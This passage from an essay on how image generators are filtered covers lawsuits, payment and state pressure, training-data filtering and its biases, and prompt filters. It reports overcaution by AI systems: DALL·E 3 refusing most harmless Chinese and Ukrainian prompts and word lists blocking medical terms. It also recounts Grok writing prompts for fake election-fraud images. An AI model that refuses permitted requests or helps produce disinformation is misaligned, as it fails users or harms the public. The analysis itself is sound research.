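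Minnesota then tried to regulate the tool itself. Its law, in force from 1 August 2026, forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create a realistic image that adds an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, which tracks the case. xAI sued in July on free-speech grounds, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department supported the company. In September a district judge refused to suspend the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But on 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota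 law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI told the court that its image tool has "rigorous protections", and it has begun to sue users it accuses of evading them.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns undressing apps and Grok's part in them but considers the law far too broad. The size of the penalty partly supports this objection. If only one forbidden picture in a thousand led to a fine, L would be $500, and with a gain of 5 cents per harmless picture the threshold would fall to about one in 10,000. A provider would then have a strong reason to refuse a patient who wants to see, on a photograph of her own body, how a reconstructed breast might look. But a law that punishes only publication would not cover someone who makes fake nudes of a classmate and keeps them. Lawmakers could partly resolve this conflict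 with an explicit exception for consent, though the filter would still need some way to verify it.

### Studio characters and living artists

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The legal commentary *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) describes two accusations of copyright infringement: that Midjourney copied the studios' characters in training, and that it delivers pictures of them to subscribers. The characters include Yoda, Bart Simpson and Superman, according to The Art Newspaper (2026). Midjourney argues that its training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

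The studios' complaint argues that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity and could block their characters in the same way. Warner Bros. also alleged that Midjourney had at first stopped subscribers from animating such characters, then lifted the restriction. If so, the company loosened a copyright filter while a copyright suit was pending, the opposite of what a simple reading of the interest explanation predicts. Sizov (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that the studios' lead lawyer has said the studios do not want to close the company, only to stop it copying their films and programmes. Midjourney could hardly comply without removing material from its training data, filtering characters, or both.

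By October 2026 the court had combined the suits, and the parties were still gathering evidence. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a protocol that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Few outsiders have had such access to a closed generator's training set.

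Midjourney has had less success in getting evidence from the studios. In June the court declined to make them disclose the prompts that had failed to produce the pictures in their complaint. Without those failed attempts, the pictures show that Midjourney can draw Darth Vader but not how readily it does so, which matters if the court has to judge whether the company took reasonable precautions. Midjourney has asked for a review of the ruling.

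A second dispute, over whether Midjourney is liable for its users' infringement, could matter more for filters. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, in a case between Cox Communications and Sony Music. Midjourney argues that the ruling defeats the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, because there is no evidence that it encouraged them, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. If Midjourney wins this point, providers will face less legal risk from what their users type and have less reason to filter character names. The studios' claims about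 Midjourney's own copying would remain.

Rules on artistic style have a weaker legal basis. US copyright protects particular works and characters but not a style, so OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists, which dates from DALL·E 3 in 2023, gives artists more protection than the law does. The refusal seems to reflect concern for artists, or at least for their goodwill, but it doesn't cover studios. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it told reporters that it still allowed the styles of whole studios. Users made huge numbers of portraits in the style of Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. It is hard to justify, on grounds of harm, protecting an individual illustrator but not an animator who has a studio. The distinction does spare OpenAI complaints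 from named artists without restricting the generator's most popular use.

### Card processors and app stores

A payment company can get a site to change its rules without going to court. CivitAI depends on users who buy credits to generate pictures, many of them sexual. In April 2025 it tightened its rules on sexual content, banning depictions of incest among other things, and told users that payment companies required the changes. Its card processor withdrew anyway in May because, according to CivitAI, the company did not want to serve a site with explicit AI-generated content. Within days CivitAI also banned all models and pictures that depict real people, whether sexual or not.

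CivitAI cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that same week, and European AI rules as reasons for its ban on real people, so the payment processor was not the only cause. The ban had an obvious benefit, because models of real women had made it easy to produce fake nudes. But it also meant that users could no longer share a model for drawing politicians in satirical cartoons.

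Payment processors are in turn accountable to the card networks. Mastercard's rules bar merchants from transactions that are illegal or could damage its brand, and list images of non-consensual sexual behaviour as an example. "Brand damage" is a commercial standard with no counterpart in criminal law, and neither the site's users nor the people pictured can appeal against how a processor interprets it. For a small company, losing card payments may well be a greater threat than a lawsuit, which takes years and may fail.

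App stores hold similar power over products that people use mainly on phones. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. The regulators were acting at the same time, so the request's separate effect on xAI is impossible to judge.

### What China requires

In China, the government decides much of what must be blocked. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the duty to filter to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and a set of rules on online content from 2020, which forbid material that "incites subversion of state power" or endangers national security. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply these principles to models that serve the public in mainland China. Their output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not damage the country's image. The measures also ban obscenity, violence and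 ethnic hatred, much as American usage policies do. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

A 2024 technical standard set numerical requirements for this. Providers should discard a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. In tests, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. No US law contains a limit on over-refusal like the second one. The authorities also decide which questions belong on each list.

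Researchers have tested Chinese chatbots much more thoroughly than Chinese image generators. In 2022 The Decoder reported that ERNIE-ViLG, from the search company Baidu, refused to draw Tiananmen Square. *Chinese AI Video Startup Blocks Sensitive Images* recounts a 2025 test by the news site TechCrunch of Sand AI, a start-up whose product turns a picture into a video. It rejected uploads of President Xi Jinping, the "Tank Man" photograph from 1989, Taiwan's flag and symbols of Hong Kong's democracy movement. Renaming the files made no difference, so the filter must have examined the pictures themselves. Anyone may download the model, but running it takes four to eight high-end Nvidia chips, so most people can only use the filtered website. A competitor, MiniMax, also blocked Xi but accepted pictures of Tiananmen Square, so companies subject to the same law evidently interpret it differently.

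Evidence from chatbots suggests how large the effect could be. In a study of nine models and 145 political questions, Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and Western ones at most 3%, according to CEIAS. These figures can't be applied to image generators, because a political question is a much more direct test than an ordinary request for an image. Refusal rates also miss subtler distortion. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured how often Chinese models adopted the state's framing when describing sensitive pictures, with 54 trials per picture. A generator could do the equivalent by drawing Tiananmen Square as a sunny tourist site whatever year the user asks for, which an audit would not count as a refusal.

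Political filtering may also affect products outside China. In tests by Meta's Oversight Board, models from four American companies, including Meta, were more than twice as likely to decline to criticise a government that restricts political speech as one in a freer country, Fortune (2026) reports. Censored training data is one possible cause. The Board tested requests for criticism, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for political cartoons.

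### Testing the interest explanation

The Chinese cases fit the interest explanation best, because the risk to providers is explicit and their filtering matches it. Sand AI's users harm nobody by uploading the Tank Man photograph, but the company could lose permission to operate. The Guardian's hijab test is the opposite case and also fits, because few laws address such edits and most of the chatbots complied. Microsoft tightened its Designer tool in early 2024 after fake pornographic pictures of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post reached 47 million views. In the audit by Riccio and colleagues later that year, the generators censored 24% of 805 attempts, Microsoft's most often and Midjourney's least. A large listed company has more reputation to lose than a small private one, so the explanation predicts this ranking. But the ranking could easily be a coincidence, since the audit covered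 only five models.

Concern for other people seems to explain some rules better than self-interest does. OpenAI's protection of living artists has gaps, but it goes beyond what copyright law requires. The company also lost some adult customers by treating faces of uncertain age as children's, although a company that feared only a scandal would have done the same. Its 2025 decision to allow pictures of public figures is harder to classify, because it exposed OpenAI to more complaints but also made the product more attractive than its rivals. A defender of the interest explanation can count the extra customers as part of b and say that the threshold moved as predicted. But almost any decision then counts as self-interest, so the explanation is testable only if the critic specifies the provider's losses and gains before looking at what it did.

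Other refusals look like plain mistakes. Midjourney used to reject any prompt with the word "cervix", as Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, recalls. A 2025 filter design, *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), lists "baby", "recipes" and "tutorial" among its blocked topics. No court or regulator asks for that. (The same design also treats "portrait of the leader" and "martyr" as sensitive, which probably does reflect Chinese law.)

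The clearest candidate for error comes from *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). The study tested three image models with prompts in several languages and counted a refusal only if every attempt failed, which for DALL·E 3 meant 25 attempts. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of prompts in simplified Chinese for a Chinese context, 66% of those for Taiwan, 52% of Ukrainian prompts and 50% of Russian prompts. In English-speaking contexts, it refused less than 17%. It's hard to think of an interest that would make OpenAI so much stricter towards Taiwanese and Ukrainian users than towards Americans. Google's Imagen 3 refused nothing in the same test, although Google has at least as much to lose. OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused no more than 20% in any category, with no major skew, so OpenAI could evidently reduce the problem without a change in the law.

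Providers' self-interest may still explain why such mistakes last. Generating a fake nude can lead to a regulator's investigation, while wrongly refusing a request in Ukrainian will at worst annoy the user. A provider that first fixes the errors that could hurt it most will leave wrongful refusals for later, even if no one at the company decided that Ukrainians should get fewer pictures.

Testing generators before and after a change in the law could distinguish between these explanations better than comparing companies. Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August 2026, and a court suspended it on 2 October. An auditor could have sent the same harmless edit requests from Minnesota and neighbouring Wisconsin before, during and after those two months, to see whether refusals rose only where the fine applied and fell again after the suspension.

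## Removing pictures from the training data

A provider can change its prompt filter within a day of a court ruling, but it chooses the training data long before a model's release. Users also have trouble telling that pictures were filtered out of that data, because the model draws the missing subject badly instead of refusing.

### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

Few developers explain their data filters in detail. OpenAI did so for DALL·E 2, its 2022 model, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content before training. Nobody could sort that many pictures by hand, so it trained classifiers:

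1. Staff wrote a specification of what belonged in each category.
2. They gathered a few hundred examples for each, some that fitted the specification and some that did not.
3. They improved the classifiers by active learning, in which software picks out the pictures that would teach a classifier most and people label only those.
4. They ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset, with thresholds that favoured recall over precision.

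The team used active learning to correct two kinds of error. To reduce false positives, they set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged nearly every forbidden picture, along with a larger number of harmless ones. People labelled the flagged pictures, and training on these labels taught the classifier to leave similar harmless pictures alone. This method could not find forbidden pictures that the classifier missed, so the team also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which forbidden pictures they tended to miss. Software then searched the full collection for similar pictures, and people labelled these too.

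OpenAI set the final thresholds to remove all the bad data, even though this also removed much good data. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model something new later, but that making it forget something is much harder. That is true, but a developer will only add the missing material if somebody notices that it is missing.

The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed pictures did not violate its content policy. In a collection of 400 million pictures, filters like these would discard 20 million, including more than 10 million that complied with the policy.

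### Fewer women after filtering

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with identical settings, one on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent content, as intended, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

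OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The classifiers had processed only the pictures, so the captions gave a separate measure of what the filtering had removed. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6%.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, for instance if the definition of sexual content included a bare chest only on a woman. OpenAI did not measure how much each cause contributed.

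The drop in word counts looks too small to explain the male CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, cuts of 14% and 6% would leave 86 mentions of women for every 94 of men. Perhaps the filter removed some kinds of pictures of women much more often than others, or the model exaggerated a slight imbalance. OpenAI does not report how many pictures it generated for the prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the two models differed only in their data, so comparing them gives much better evidence of cause and effect than comparing two commercial products.

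### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI gave more weight to some of the remaining pictures instead of restoring the ones it had removed. In its example, a dataset is half dogs and half cats, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. The remaining data is one-third dogs, so a model trained on it would probably draw too few of them. OpenAI corrects this by multiplying the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by two for every dog, which has the same effect as showing the model each dog twice.

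Real pictures don't come sorted into dogs and cats, so OpenAI trained another classifier to do the job automatically. It received equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had to estimate which dataset each came from. The weight of a picture is

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier puts the chance that a picture came from the unfiltered data at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the classifier saw equal numbers from both datasets, this ratio shows how much more common such pictures were before filtering than after. With 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, the calculation runs as follows:

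| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| After filtering | 250 (33.3%) | 500 (66.7%) |
| P(unfiltered given the image) | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.60 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.667) = 0.43 |
| Weight | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 | 0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75 |
| Pictures × weight | 375 | 375 |

Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, and the two groups are equal again.

After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" ended within 1% of their original levels, and most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to theirs. But the unfiltered model already drew more male CEOs than female ones, and reweighting is meant only to restore that model's behavior.

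It also cannot bring back a subject that has disappeared. If the filter removes every dog, P(filtered | image) is zero for dogs and the formula divides by zero. No other weight would help, because there is no dog picture to apply it to. The method does little better when a subject has almost disappeared. If one dog picture remains beside 500 cat pictures, the dog picture would need 500 times the weight of each cat picture, and the model would learn that particular dog rather than what dogs have in common.

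OpenAI's earlier image models sometimes reproduced training pictures verbatim, and all the pictures they copied had near-duplicates in the data. The company removed near-duplicates, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter. The new model copied no pictures in a test with 50,000 prompts, and human evaluators slightly preferred its output. So a cut about five times as large as the safety filters' did not visibly harm the model, presumably because much of what it removed was redundant. Giving a few rare pictures a very large weight in training could make copying more likely, since it has a similar effect to duplicating them.

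Reweighting can also restore a broad category but leave a gap inside it. OpenAI deliberately kept the second classifier simple, so that it would recognise broad kinds of pictures and not learn the filter's exact rule. Suppose the filter has removed pictures of nursing mothers and kept pictures of women in offices. The classifier may detect that women are scarce and give more weight to the pictures that remain, which show women in offices. The word "woman" then returns to its old frequency, but breastfeeding is still missing.

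For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI said in its system card, without giving figures, that this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against pictures of women. By default, the new model drew people who looked disproportionately white, young and female, which OpenAI tried to offset by adding more varied descriptions to prompts. An early version also produced suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, from some innocent prompts, such as one for a picnic in a park. The looser filters may have contributed to this, but OpenAI does not say so.

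### Filtering for "quality"

Developers discard far more pictures for poor quality than for sex or violence. One common test uses CLIP to score how well a picture matches its caption and drops the pair if the score is too low. Developers want this test because alt-text from the web often doesn't describe the picture. Many sites leave it empty, fill it with a word such as "image" or write it to attract search engines. For LAION-5B, the collection behind the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the CLIP test reduced about 50 billion pairs to between 5 and 6 billion.

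In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined which pictures such a filter drops. They used 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a web collection in the academic benchmark DataComp. Like DataComp's developers, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. The cut-off was 0.243, and 3.84 million pairs remained.

CommonPool has no information about who is in the pictures, so the team ran 100,000 of them through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. The filter had kept male faces only 3.8 percentage points more often, but that is a large difference when so few pictures survive. These figures fit pass rates of about 28.6% for male faces and 24.8% for female ones, which would leave about 406 of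 1,421 male faces and 248 of 1,000 female ones.

Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group with few pictures to begin with loses a larger share of them. They repeated the analysis with a second method, which compared each face with photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. Its counts imply a smaller change in the same direction, from 26% more men to 39% more. The exact figures depend on the labelling software, which makes more mistakes with some groups than with others and recognises only two genders.

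The pattern varied with age. Among people who looked younger than 20, female faces were more common than male ones and survived the filter more often. Older women fared worst compared with men of the same age. By inferred race, the filter dropped Asian faces most often, followed by white, Latino and Black ones. White faces made up two-thirds of the sample, so the filter did not amplify the existing racial imbalance.

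Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" failed the filter much more often than captions that named other identities, possibly because sexual orientation is rarely visible in a photograph, so CLIP may give even an accurate caption a low score. The filter also favoured stereotyped combinations. Captions with "career" or "technology" passed more often when they mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women.

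Websites from non-Western countries also lost more of their pictures. Language explains much of this, since CLIP learned mainly from English captions. English text passed 48% of the time, more than text in any other common language. Among English captions alone, the gap between countries shrank and in some comparisons disappeared. A photograph of a wedding in Hanoi with a good Vietnamese caption can fail the filter just because CLIP processes Vietnamese poorly.

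The audit does not show that CLIP dropped anyone because of their gender or origin. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text, for example, and their pictures would then pass more often under any sensible test of captions. The team also did not train an image generator on the two versions of the data, so the effect on finished pictures is an inference. OpenAI's findings with GLIDE make that inference reasonable, but the 63.9% does not measure any generator's output.

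The CLIP filter was not a safety filter either. DataComp's developers had already removed what their NSFW classifiers flagged before applying it. Hong and colleagues still found 211 sexually explicit captions in a sample of about 400,000 pairs, from which they estimated that the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs contained 6 to 7 million. Eleven of the 211 also passed the CLIP filter. That rate, about 5%, is well below the average, but some pornographic captions stayed in the data while the filter removed harmless captions about gay people.

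### Malformed bodies in Stable Diffusion

Users of Stable Diffusion have twice blamed the filtering of nudity from the training data for bad anatomy in generated images, first with version 2.0 in November 2022 and again with version 3 in June 2024. The evidence is better for version 2.0.

Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with LAION's NSFW detector, which estimates the chance that a picture is unsafe. The model card on Hugging Face gives the threshold as 0.1, so the filter removed pictures with more than an estimated 10% chance of being unsafe. The company soon admitted that this was too strict. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the data had improved the model's pictures of buildings, interiors and wildlife, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". As a result, users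 had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

Version 2.1 followed within weeks. According to the model card (see jilijeanlouis's proposed correction, *Fix typo README.md*), Stability AI made it by training version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps at a threshold of 0.98. The company reported better anatomy and hands, and said the new setting still removed adult content. That can be true only if the detector scored nearly all explicit pictures very close to 1.

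The developer confirmed that the filter had removed many pictures of people and that some were false positives. How much this worsened the anatomy in generated images is less certain, because version 2.1 had 210,000 extra training steps as well as a looser filter. A fair test would have trained version 2.0 for the same number of extra steps at the old filter threshold and compared the results with version 2.1.

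Users also complained that version 2.0 no longer produced pictures in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski when asked, and some concluded that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that it had not. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed the change to the way the new version encoded text. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with another text encoder, which evidently did not connect Rutkowski's name with the pictures in the same way.

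Users of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium got images of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that many of them blamed the removal of adult content. Justin Maier, the head of CivitAI, had already made this argument about an earlier model, claiming that if a model had not learned genitals properly, it would also draw odd fingers. The reporter could not confirm the theory, and Stability AI did not respond to a request for comment.

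*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper behind the model, confirms that the developers removed explicit content from the training data, along with duplicates and pictures with low aesthetic scores. In its later *License Update*, Stability AI attributed the faults mainly to body poses and words that were too rare in the training set, and did not mention nudity. A strict filter for explicit content could well have made some poses rare, for example if it often flagged people lying down, but so could the aesthetic filter or the original choice of data. The model also had a new architecture that its developers were still learning to use.

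The theory about nudity explains some of the faults better than others. Pictures of clothed people also show hands, so a lack of nudes is a poor explanation for mangled fingers unless the filter removed a large share of all pictures of people, as it did for version 2.0. There is no comparable admission for version 3, so the claim that a nudity filter spoiled its anatomy is plausible but unproven.

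### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Mostaque defended the filter in version 2.0 by saying that no critic had given a comprehensible reason to publish a model trained on both NSFW content and pictures of children, The Decoder reported. A model trained on both may be able to combine them into images of child sexual abuse, even if its training data contained no such images. The provider of a closed product can try to catch these images with an output filter, but users of an open-weight model can delete that filter. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to leave one of the two subjects out of the training data.

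The data also contained pictures of abuse. In 2023 the researcher David Thiel searched LAION-5B, partly by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images. Hong and colleagues write that Thiel identified thousands of abuse images, and 404 Media reported that people had verified more than a thousand. LAION's own NSFW classifier had failed to flag some of the images. LAION took the collection offline in December 2023, but developers had already trained earlier versions of Stable Diffusion on data from it.

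Child sexual abuse images should be removed because each copy violates a real child again, and a model may learn from it how to make more. Hash matching hardly affects other users because it removes known abuse images and very little else, but it finds only pictures that somebody has already identified. Classifiers have to look for the rest, and they also flag some harmless pictures by mistake.

Filtering the data does not stop a determined abuser. Mostaque reminded critics that they could train Stable Diffusion further on adult material, and a person who wants to produce abuse images can do the same. But the filter means that person must first collect pictures and train the model on them, whereas an unfiltered model could produce such images on the day of its release. I think that is a meaningful gain for a model that anyone can download.

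The argument about combining subjects supports removing pornography from the training data of an open model that also learns from pictures of children. It gives much less support to a filter threshold of 0.1, which removed so many pictures of ordinary people that Stability AI abandoned it within weeks.

### How developers filter now

MONET, an open dataset from the company Jasper, shows how such a filter works in 2026. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, started with about 2.9 billion pictures, mostly from LAION-5B's English part and a similar collection called COYO, and kept 103.8 million:

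| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | – | 2.9 billion |
| Small or unattractive pictures, and duplicates within each source | nearly 2.8 billion | 121.1 million |
| Safety filters | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
| Remaining duplicates | about 7 million | 111.5 million |
| Stock-photo sites, watermarks and more small pictures | about 8 million | 103.8 million |

The safety filters account for a tiny share of the pictures removed. Most were removed in the first stage, when the team dropped LAION and COYO pictures that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or had an aesthetic score below 5. Software assigns this score by predicting how attractive people would find a picture. Aubin and colleagues do not report how many pictures were dropped for their aesthetic score alone, but a model trained on the rest will have had few examples of pictures that the software rates as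 ugly.

For safety, the team first kept only the LAION pictures that also appear in Re-LAION, the cleaned version of the collection. This removed 1.29 million pictures. They then ran three NSFW detectors: their own, Falcon and one from the dating app Bumble. They removed any picture that at least one detector flagged, which took out another 1.19 million.

Under this rule, using more detectors catches more forbidden pictures but also removes more harmless ones. Suppose each of the three detectors misses 10% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. All three miss a forbidden picture only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, but at least one wrongly flags a harmless picture 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of the time. Real detectors tend to make some of the same errors, which weakens both effects.

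Aubin and colleagues found that pictures near the threshold of Bumble's detector were mostly mildly unsafe or even safe, and that the nudity in them was typically in sculptures and paintings. The detector's developers were dealing with nude photographs in private messages, which helps explain why it handles nude art badly. Many of the pictures that Falcon rejected were not clearly unsafe either. Aubin and colleagues accept that their strategy may discard safe pictures, but they do not estimate how many. They also checked for forbidden pictures that the filters had missed by inspecting the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of NSFW images. They found nothing harmful, but this is a very light check for a pool of more than 100 million pictures.

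Other developers filter their data in a similar way, often with the same tools. *HiDream-I1* (2025), another image model, used three classifiers from LAION to remove unsafe, unattractive and watermarked pictures. Stability AI had used LAION's NSFW detector for version 2.0, and MONET uses LAION's aesthetic score. If one of these classifiers misjudges a kind of picture, several supposedly independent models will lack it.

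Aubin and colleagues trained one model on MONET and an identical one on 103.8 million random pictures from the original pool. The MONET model did better on the usual measures, following prompts more closely and getting higher aesthetic scores. The comparison covers the whole process, including new and more detailed captions, so it does not show that the safety filters helped. It also partly rewards the model for a quality the team had selected for, and none of the three measures tests whether the model can still draw a nude sculpture.

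A software audit of about 5 million MONET pictures found men and women roughly balanced, but most settings were European or North American, and both the lightest and the darkest skin tones were scarce. The team attributes these biases largely to the sources, which had already been filtered, since LAION's developers used CLIP to select its image-caption pairs. The team also left out the non-English part of LAION-5B because translation is a more reliable way to get captions in other languages. But translating captions into Vietnamese, for example, does not add pictures of weddings in Hanoi to the dataset.

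Image generators made about 13% of the pictures in MONET, or 13.8 million. The team had a language model expand the prompts, with instructions to remove unsafe content, and then ran the results through the same NSFW detectors. In a smaller experiment, a moderate share of synthetic pictures improved how well a model followed its prompts, while training only on synthetic pictures made its output much less varied. Synthetic pictures also carry over gaps from the generators that made them. If those generators were trained on too few pictures of nursing mothers, the next model is unlikely to learn what breastfeeding looks like from their output.

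## Blocking and rewriting prompts

A prompt filter checks the text of a request and can reject it before any picture is made. It can block a nude statue even if the model was trained on thousands of photographs of classical sculpture. Providers have used three kinds of filter, roughly in this order: word lists, trained text classifiers, and language models that check the request against a written policy. Providers have mostly kept the older kinds when adding newer ones. According to OpenAI, a request to DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in 2023 had to get past blocklists, a classifier and ChatGPT's own refusals. The prompt "a museum visitor looking at a nude statue" is a useful test for all three kinds because it contains a suspicious word but describes something a school group might see.

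### Word lists

Software compares the prompt with a list of forbidden terms and refuses the request if it finds a match. It ignores the surrounding words, so it refuses "nude" before an actress's name and before "statue" alike. Such lists would explain why every model in the audit by Riccio and colleagues rejected a similar request. A list also fails to block a forbidden picture if the user describes it without a listed word. Providers like lists because they cost almost nothing to run and staff can add a word within minutes of a scandal.

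In 2023, a journalist writing about efforts to outlaw abortion pills asked DALL·E 2 and Midjourney for "pills used in medication abortion" in the style of Matisse. Both blocked the request, according to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*. Midjourney replied that the word "abortion" was banned and warned that users who got around the filter could lose access. DALL·E 2 replied only that the request might not follow its content policy, so the journalist could not tell what kind of filter had stopped it.

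MIT Technology Review reported that Midjourney banned medical terms such as "fallopian tubes", "uterine" and "sperm" but allowed "liver" and "kidney". The Intercept later reported that "condom", "IUD" and "speculum" were also banned. Midjourney allowed "stethoscope", which produced pictures of an antique instrument.

Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, thought the companies banned words because it was the cheapest and quickest way to keep sexist and pornographic output away from users, not because they meant to censor information about women's health. But he objected that the bans produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives" and made scientific discussion of reproduction nearly impossible. Midjourney's ban also failed to keep out anti-abortion propaganda. One user had made a picture of a fried egg with an embryo in the yolk, labelled as a breakfast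 from Planned Parenthood, a US abortion provider.

It is unclear whether either company still blocks the subject. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told the journalist that he was testing a smarter system that would not rely on banned words, but Midjourney still rejected the word "nude" in the 2024 audit. OpenAI has replaced DALL·E 2 with newer models and dropped "Health" from its list of forbidden categories. The 2023 finding is therefore weak evidence about today's products, though it is good evidence of how word lists affect a contested subject.

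### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a model trained on messages with labels such as "sexual", "violent" or "acceptable", and it scores each new message for each category. Unlike a list of banned words, it takes the words around a term into account.

A much simplified classifier shows how. Suppose that training has given it a starting value of −2 for sexual content and a weight for each word: +3 for "nude", −1.5 for "statue" and −1 for "museum". It adds these up to a sum s and converts the sum into a probability:

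p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For the prompt about the museum visitor and the nude statue, s = −2 + 3 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, which gives p = 0.18. The prompt passes if the threshold is 0.5 but fails if a cautious provider has set it at 0.1. If the user writes "a museum visitor looking at a nude", as an art historian might, s rises to 0 and p to 0.50, though the request is just as innocent. Real classifiers weigh words in combination instead of adding fixed amounts, but they too depend on the examples they learned from. If "nude" appeared in those examples mostly in requests for pornography, the word tends to raise the museum prompt's score as well.

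A classifier trained mainly on English will also make more mistakes in other languages. This may partly explain why DALL·E 3 refused so many harmless prompts in Chinese and Ukrainian.

Even a perfect reading of a prompt would not reveal what the picture will look like. OpenAI ran into this problem when training a filter for finished images. It first used a text classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and gave each picture the label of its prompt. Some flagged prompts produced harmless pictures, and the wrong labels made the new filter worse. Likewise, a provider that blocks on the prompt alone can stop users from generating pictures that would have been harmless.

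### Language models that read a policy

The third kind of filter gives the request to a language model together with rules written in ordinary language. If the rules ban sexual nudity but exempt art, the model can apply the exemption to a statue in a museum. It can also use the earlier conversation as context. A provider can change such a filter by editing a sentence, whereas changing a classifier requires new examples and more training.

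A filter can be only as good as the policy it applies. OpenAI's 2024 rules prohibited even non-explicit nudity, and a model that applied them literally would refuse the museum visitor's request, just as a word list would. Gaps in a policy can also let harmful prompts through. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an example from Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. His team asked several chatbots for a hundred prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote the prompts. It warned that some of the results could lead to civil unrest, but said that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity.

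Norden suspects that Grok had consulted its developer's published instructions, whose list of forbidden activities did not include election disinformation. In later runs Grok no longer made the remark but still wrote the prompts, so the missing rule may not have been the only cause.

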